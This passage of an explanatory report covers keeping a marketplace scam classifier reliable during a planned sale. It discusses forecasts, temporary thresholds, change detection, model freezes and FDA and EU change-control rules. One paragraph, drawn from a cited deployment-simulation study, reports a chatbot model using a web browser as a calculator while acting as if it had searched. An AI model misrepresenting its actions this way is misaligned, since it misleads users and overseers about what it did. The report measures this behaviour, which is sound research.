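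These experiments used tabular data and images and did not test safety classifiers. WATCH also needs correct labels as it runs. Its false-alarm guarantee assumes that the estimated weights are right, and Leong's results show that this assumption can fail badly with text embeddings. WATCH can also misidentify the cause of a change. If a new rule takes effect on the first day of a sale, both monitors may react, and the system would attribute this to an extreme change in the inputs.

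### When a correction outlasts the event

A correction for a one-day sale can do harm if it stays in place afterward. If the marketplace leaves its threshold at 0.83 after the harmful share returns to 1%, it will let too many scams through, as though wrongly blocking a message were five times as bad as missing a scam. Meta's emergency thresholds, still in place two months after the attack on Israel, carried the opposite risk of removing too many harmless posts.

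The online conformal method undoes its own corrections slowly. Suppose a sale lowers αₜ to 0.02. Each correct set raises it by 0.0005, so getting back to 0.10 takes at least 160 labels, or eight hours at 20 labels an hour. Until then, reviewers get more messages than necessary. If labels take three days to arrive, errors from a one-day sale will start to enlarge the sets only after the sale is over.

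Retraining is harder to undo. *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a test of two AI systems that revise their own instructions from experience. The researchers changed the mix of tasks and then changed it back. One system's score on requests about mobile data fell by 0.5 and never recovered, while the other's fell by 0.233 and later recovered. Each system was run only once, so the test shows that lasting damage is possible but not how common it is. Xin and colleagues did not test their updated classifier on the older comments, so it is unclear whether DriftGuard has this problem.

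A correction is easier to reverse if you keep the original model, as Alibaba did when it fine-tuned a separate copy for its sales. But returning to the original on a fixed schedule can lower accuracy. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) examines a method that fully resets a continually adapting model every 1,000 batches of data. About 40% of the resets lowered accuracy, and after those, the model needed an average of 214 batches to recover. A partial reset lowered accuracy almost as often, but the loss was less than a quarter as large and recovery took 32 batches.

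Traffic may not go back to normal on the day a sale ends. Before removing a correction, the marketplace could run the original and corrected versions of the check on the same recently labelled messages and keep whichever makes fewer serious errors.

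## A monitoring plan for a known date

Suppose the marketplace schedules a two-day sale for November, and its safety team wants the claim about the scam classifier to stay valid throughout. The plan below is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole, though researchers have tested many of its parts separately, mostly on other problems.

| Part of the plan | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Forecasting volume from dates and discounts | Nearly halved forecast errors for promoted products in US stores |
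| Reusing data from past sales | Worked at Alibaba for predicting purchases |
| Replaying recent traffic | OpenAI tested it on new chatbot models |
| Sampling messages by score | Simulations and one set of card payments |
| Telling a detector the likely date | Theory, simulations and a few real data series |
| Comparing a sale with its forecast | Engineers do this, but with little formal evaluation |
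| Event register, absolute harm limit, expiry dates | Reasoning and past incidents only |

### Before the sale

The plan starts with a register of coming events. Each entry gives the event's date, its expected size, the part of the check's scope that will change, and an owner who must tell the safety team if the details change. The register records knowledge that would otherwise stay in the kind of chat messages and personal notes that Leest and colleagues describe.

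The team then forecasts the volume and mix of traffic. Its earlier forecast was 4.9 million messages a day (90% interval: 3.3 to 7.4 million), with about half of them concerning late parcels.

Next, it runs the current classifier on labelled messages from last year's sale, reweighted to match this year's forecast mix. If the false positive rate is 3.8% on messages about parcels and 2.2% on the rest, last year's mix, with 30% of messages about parcels, gives an overall rate of 2.7%. This year's forecast share of 50% gives 3.0%.

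Because scammers change their scripts between sales, the test set should combine honest messages from the last sale with scams from the past few weeks.

### Tests built from recent traffic

OpenAI has also built tests from recent traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the company can forecast a chatbot model's behaviour:

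1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and use another model to count the known kinds.
4. Treat the share of bad replies as a forecast of the rate after release.
5. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare.

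The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a test made of difficult prompts. Forecast rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

A much simpler forecast did nearly as well. For GPT-5.4, now an older model, the researchers also forecast that each of 20 misbehaviours would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate than this forecast for only 11 of the 20, and its average score was no better.

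The largest error was in forecasting how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of this error came from differences between the test environment and the live one. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The marketplace should therefore send its test messages through the same servers as real ones.

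The factor of 2.5 is the more relevant figure because the marketplace expects its traffic to change, whereas OpenAI was changing the model. It would turn an expected 500 missed scams into 1,250. A sale could easily cause a larger error, because traffic usually changes more abruptly during a sale than in the weeks between two model releases. Williams and colleagues list world events and seasonal changes as limits on their forecasts.

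They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in service than from one model to the next. This suggests using the newest data, although changes to the system prompt may explain part of the variation. Older data were still useful, as forecasts from public chats collected in 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI traffic.

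### Limits and temporary settings

A harm rate of 0.1% allows 1,000 harmful messages to reach users on a normal day, but 5,000 on a day with five million messages. The plan therefore adds an absolute limit of 1,000 a day, which nobody may raise or suspend during an event. If scammers send their usual 10,000 messages, the classifier can miss up to 10% of them without exceeding the limit. If scam messages increase with traffic to 49,000, the classifier's usual 5% miss rate would let 2,450 through. The team would then have to restrict the service even though the miss rate had not changed.

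At the forecast false positive rate of 3%, the classifier would flag about 156,000 messages a day, but reviewers can read only 30,000. The system therefore has to block flagged messages automatically. Reviewers spend half their time on appeals, which is enough if up to a tenth of the 147,000 wrongly blocked senders complain. The team doesn't change the threshold, because it doesn't know whether scams will make up a smaller share of traffic.

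| Temporary change | Owner | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged message automatically | Head of safety | End of day two |
| Hold messages that the classifier has not scored in time | Operations manager | End of day two |
| Extra staff for appeals | Support manager | One week after the sale |
| Block links from accounts less than a week old, if harm reaches the limit | Duty manager | After 12 hours |

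Each change ends automatically unless its owner renews it and records a reason. Without this rule, a temporary setting can outlast its purpose, which was the risk with Meta's emergency thresholds.

### What a known date is worth

Bayesian change detection starts with a prior probability that a change has happened and updates it after each observation. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) describes Albert Shiryaev's rule, which raises an alarm when the updated probability passes a set level. Shiryaev proved that this rule is optimal under certain conditions, including that the chance of the change happening at the next step stays the same until it happens.

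A sales calendar breaks that condition. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (2007) uses a more flexible prior, called a hazard function, in which the chance of a change can depend on the time since the last one. The marketplace could also make the chance depend on the date, keeping it low on ordinary days and raising it when the sale starts.

The benefit is easy to estimate. Suppose each observation after a shift adds D to the logarithm of the odds that a shift has happened, on average. The number of observations needed is then roughly

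n = [ln(target odds) − ln(prior odds)] / D.

D is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. If the classifier's miss rate rises from 5% to about 13%, each known scam the team plants in the traffic provides about 0.05 nats. If the team wants odds of 99 to 1 before it acts, it needs (4.60 + 6.91) / 0.05, or about 230 planted scams, with a prior of 1 in 1,000. It needs 4.60 / 0.05, or about 92, with a prior of one half.

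| Prior chance of a shift | Observations needed | Time at 100 planted scams a day | Time at 400 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 230 | 55 hours | 14 hours |
| 1 in 100 | 184 | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 1 in 10 | 136 | 33 hours | 8 hours |
| 1 in 2 | 92 | 22 hours | 5.5 hours |

If the team plants 100 scams a day and doesn't know the date of the sale, the detection delay would be longer than the sale. Knowing the date cuts the delay to 22 hours. Planting four times as many scams cuts it more than knowing the date does, and the team can do both.

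A specific prior on the size of the shift can also help a Bayesian detector find it sooner, and past sales can supply one. In the examples in *Sequential Change Detection in the Presence of Unknown Parameters* (2013), a Bayesian detector became slower as its prior on the new values became vaguer, and it found no changes with one standard uninformative prior.

The prior on the date can be wrong too. If the team assumes an even chance of a shift when the true chance is 1 in 1,000, an alarm that seems 99% certain is only about 9% likely to be right. In *Pi-Change*, Jacobs and Chen (2026) use prior knowledge of likely dates to find changes in a data series, and report that their method still works well when the prior is wrong. *Conformal Changepoint Localization and Root Cause Analysis with Corrupted Observations* (2026) makes unlikely dates easier to rule out, but caps the effect. With a cap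 of 10%, the true date stays on the list of candidates at least 90% of the time, however bad the prior. Both methods could help the team work out afterwards when a problem began.

### When change is certain

A sale is certain to change the mix of traffic, so an alarm that only detects a change gives the team no new information. A useful alarm would test whether the change is larger than forecast or pushes harm over the limit.

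That question can be harder to answer. The absolute limit allows a 10% miss rate if scammers send 10,000 messages. Starting from even odds, the team would need about 1,000 planted scams to tell a 13% miss rate from a 10% one, compared with 92 to tell it from the usual 5%. The team could detect a 20% miss rate after about 100 planted scams, or six hours at 400 a day, so it can expect to catch large failures quickly during a sale, but smaller ones would take longer.

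### During the sale

Standard advice is to compare live data with data from before the event. *MLPERF06-BP03 Evaluate data drift*, a guide from Amazon Web Services, recommends taking the baseline from the training data and suggests retraining automatically when drift exceeds a critical level. During a sale, this could start retraining on messages nobody has labelled yet.

On the first day, the marketplace gets the numbers from the earlier example.

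| Signal | Ordinary day | Forecast or limit for the sale | Day one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 1 million | 3.3 to 7.4 million | 5 million |
| Share flagged | 2.93% | 1.2% to 5.9% | 2.19% |
| Scams missed | 500 | At most 1,000 | 500 |

The fall in the flagged share would be statistically significant relative to an ordinary day after about 10,000 messages, which arrive within minutes, but it is within the forecast range. That range is wide because past sales suggest false positive rates from 1% to 5%, and because the number of scams could stay at 10,000 or grow with traffic.

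The team doesn't know that the classifier missed 500 scams and has to estimate the number. Reviewers read 10,000 of the 100,000 messages that scored just below the threshold and find about 40 scams, so they estimate that this group contains about 400. They also read 5,000 of the other 4.8 million unflagged messages and probably find no scams. Even then, that larger group could contain up to about 2,900 scams, at 95% confidence. To lower this limit to 600, they would have to read 24,000 messages and find no scams, which would leave almost no time for appeals.

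So the team can't prove during the sale that harm is below the limit, and it has to act on suspicion. If reviewers find a scam among the low-scoring messages, they search all traffic for similar wording and count the copies. On a day like this one, they have about a 10% chance of finding such a scam even when nothing unusual has happened, but the search takes little enough work that an occasional unnecessary one is acceptable. If the count shows that harm has reached the limit, the duty manager blocks links from new accounts and, if that isn't enough, suspends messages between strangers.

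### After the sale

The temporary settings expire on set dates, but questions about parcels may continue for another week. So the team checks the ordinary settings against recent labelled messages before it returns to the ordinary forecast.

The team then labels the backlog, including messages that victims reported days later, and compares the results with the forecast. The false positive rate was 2.0%. Adding this to the rates from the three earlier sales (2.4%, 3.0% and 3.6%) changes the 90% range for the next sale from 1.0–5.0% to 0.9–4.6%. Each additional sale narrows the range only slightly, so the team will have to plan with wide ranges for years.

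Finally, the team stores the messages as reference data for future sales, with their labels, scores, rules, threshold and model version. It also records each message's chance of being sampled, so that later users can weight the data correctly. The team should keep part of the data out of training, because if next year's classifier is trained on all of it, there will be no unseen sale data to test it on.

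### An unannounced event and a wrong forecast

Now suppose an earthquake strikes on the second day of the sale. Users send appeals for donations, and scammers send 2,000 fake ones. The classifier scores 1,200 of the fake appeals very low and lets them through, so harm exceeds the limit. The register has no entry for an earthquake, and the planted scams are all about payments and parcels.

The usual sample of 5,000 low-scoring messages has about a 71% chance of including at least one of the fake appeals by the end of the day. Sampling only unflagged messages that mention the earthquake works much better. If there are 200,000 of them, reading 1,000 should find about six fake appeals. The plan therefore needs someone who follows the news and can add an event to the register immediately. Reviewers also need a list of genuine charities, because the wording of an appeal may not show whether it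 is fake.

The forecast can also be wrong. Suppose nine million messages arrive, well above the predicted range, and a tenth of them get no score in time. If the system delivered unscored messages, missed scams would rise to 1,450, as in the earlier overload example. The plan holds those messages instead, so missed scams stay within the limit, but 900,000 messages arrive late. The appeals queue also overflows if a tenth of the roughly 180,000 wrongly blocked senders complain.

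A forecast range can be wide enough to hide a fault. If a software bug doubled the false positive rate from 2% to 4%, the flagged share would rise to about 4.2%, still within the range, and the system would wrongly block nearly 200,000 messages a day. To catch this, the team should replay a fixed set of saved messages through the live system every hour.

### Should the team freeze the model?

Many outages at Google came from badly tested releases, which is a good reason to freeze software releases during a sale. A freeze also makes problems easier to diagnose, because a team that changes the model while the traffic is changing can't easily tell which change caused an error. And since labels arrive late, the team may be unable to check whether a retrained model is better.

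The case for adapting quickly is that scammers won't wait for the sale to end. Suppose they send 2,000 messages a day with a script that the classifier always misses, and an update would catch 80% of them, or 1,600 a day. If the update also had a 5% chance of disabling the classifier for three hours, which would let through about 1,200 scams, that risk would add only 60 scams on average. A routine improvement that raised the catch rate from 95% to 95.5% would stop just 50 more scams a day, so with the same risk it would do slightly more harm than good on the first day.

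The plan therefore freezes routine changes and allows urgent ones. Before an urgent update goes live, it must pass a test on saved messages, and the team must be able to undo it within minutes. The team should release it to a small share of traffic first. The marketplace should also ask any outside supplier to postpone updates, because these can change the model during the freeze.

When no safe update is ready, restricting the service gives the team time to prepare one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes such a case. During limited internal use of a model for long-running tasks, staff saw failures that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring, and then restored limited access.

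### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already lets companies get future changes to AI medical devices approved in advance. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends including a description of each planned change, a protocol for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

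The protocol should set pass marks in advance. If a change fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, it should record the result and not release the change. Under the guidance, manufacturers should also state how they will monitor performance and whether they will have criteria for returning to an earlier version. In one hypothetical example, a company retrains a hospital monitor to reduce false alarms, provided that it still detects nearly as many emergencies as the original. The marketplace could similarly allow a higher threshold only if the miss rate in tests stays below 10%.

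Companies have used the system for real updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the statistical targets set for the original and perform no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

But Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had such a plan. The plans are optional, and the FDA's current guidance on them, from August 2025, is not binding. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed final guidance on change plans for medical devices in general. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release.

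The EU's AI Act has a similar exception for high-risk systems. A substantial modification normally requires a new compliance assessment, unless the provider defined the change in advance and documented it at the first assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed this documentation must be.

*Article 72* of the AI Act, as published online by the EU's AI Act Service Desk, also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after release and to actively collect performance data throughout each system's lifetime. It makes no exception for sales or other unusual periods, and it does not require providers to treat them separately.

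These duties are not yet fully in effect. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 gives the European Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. The main requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses covered by these requirements. A marketplace's scam filter would probably not count as high-risk, so these rules would not require an event plan for it.
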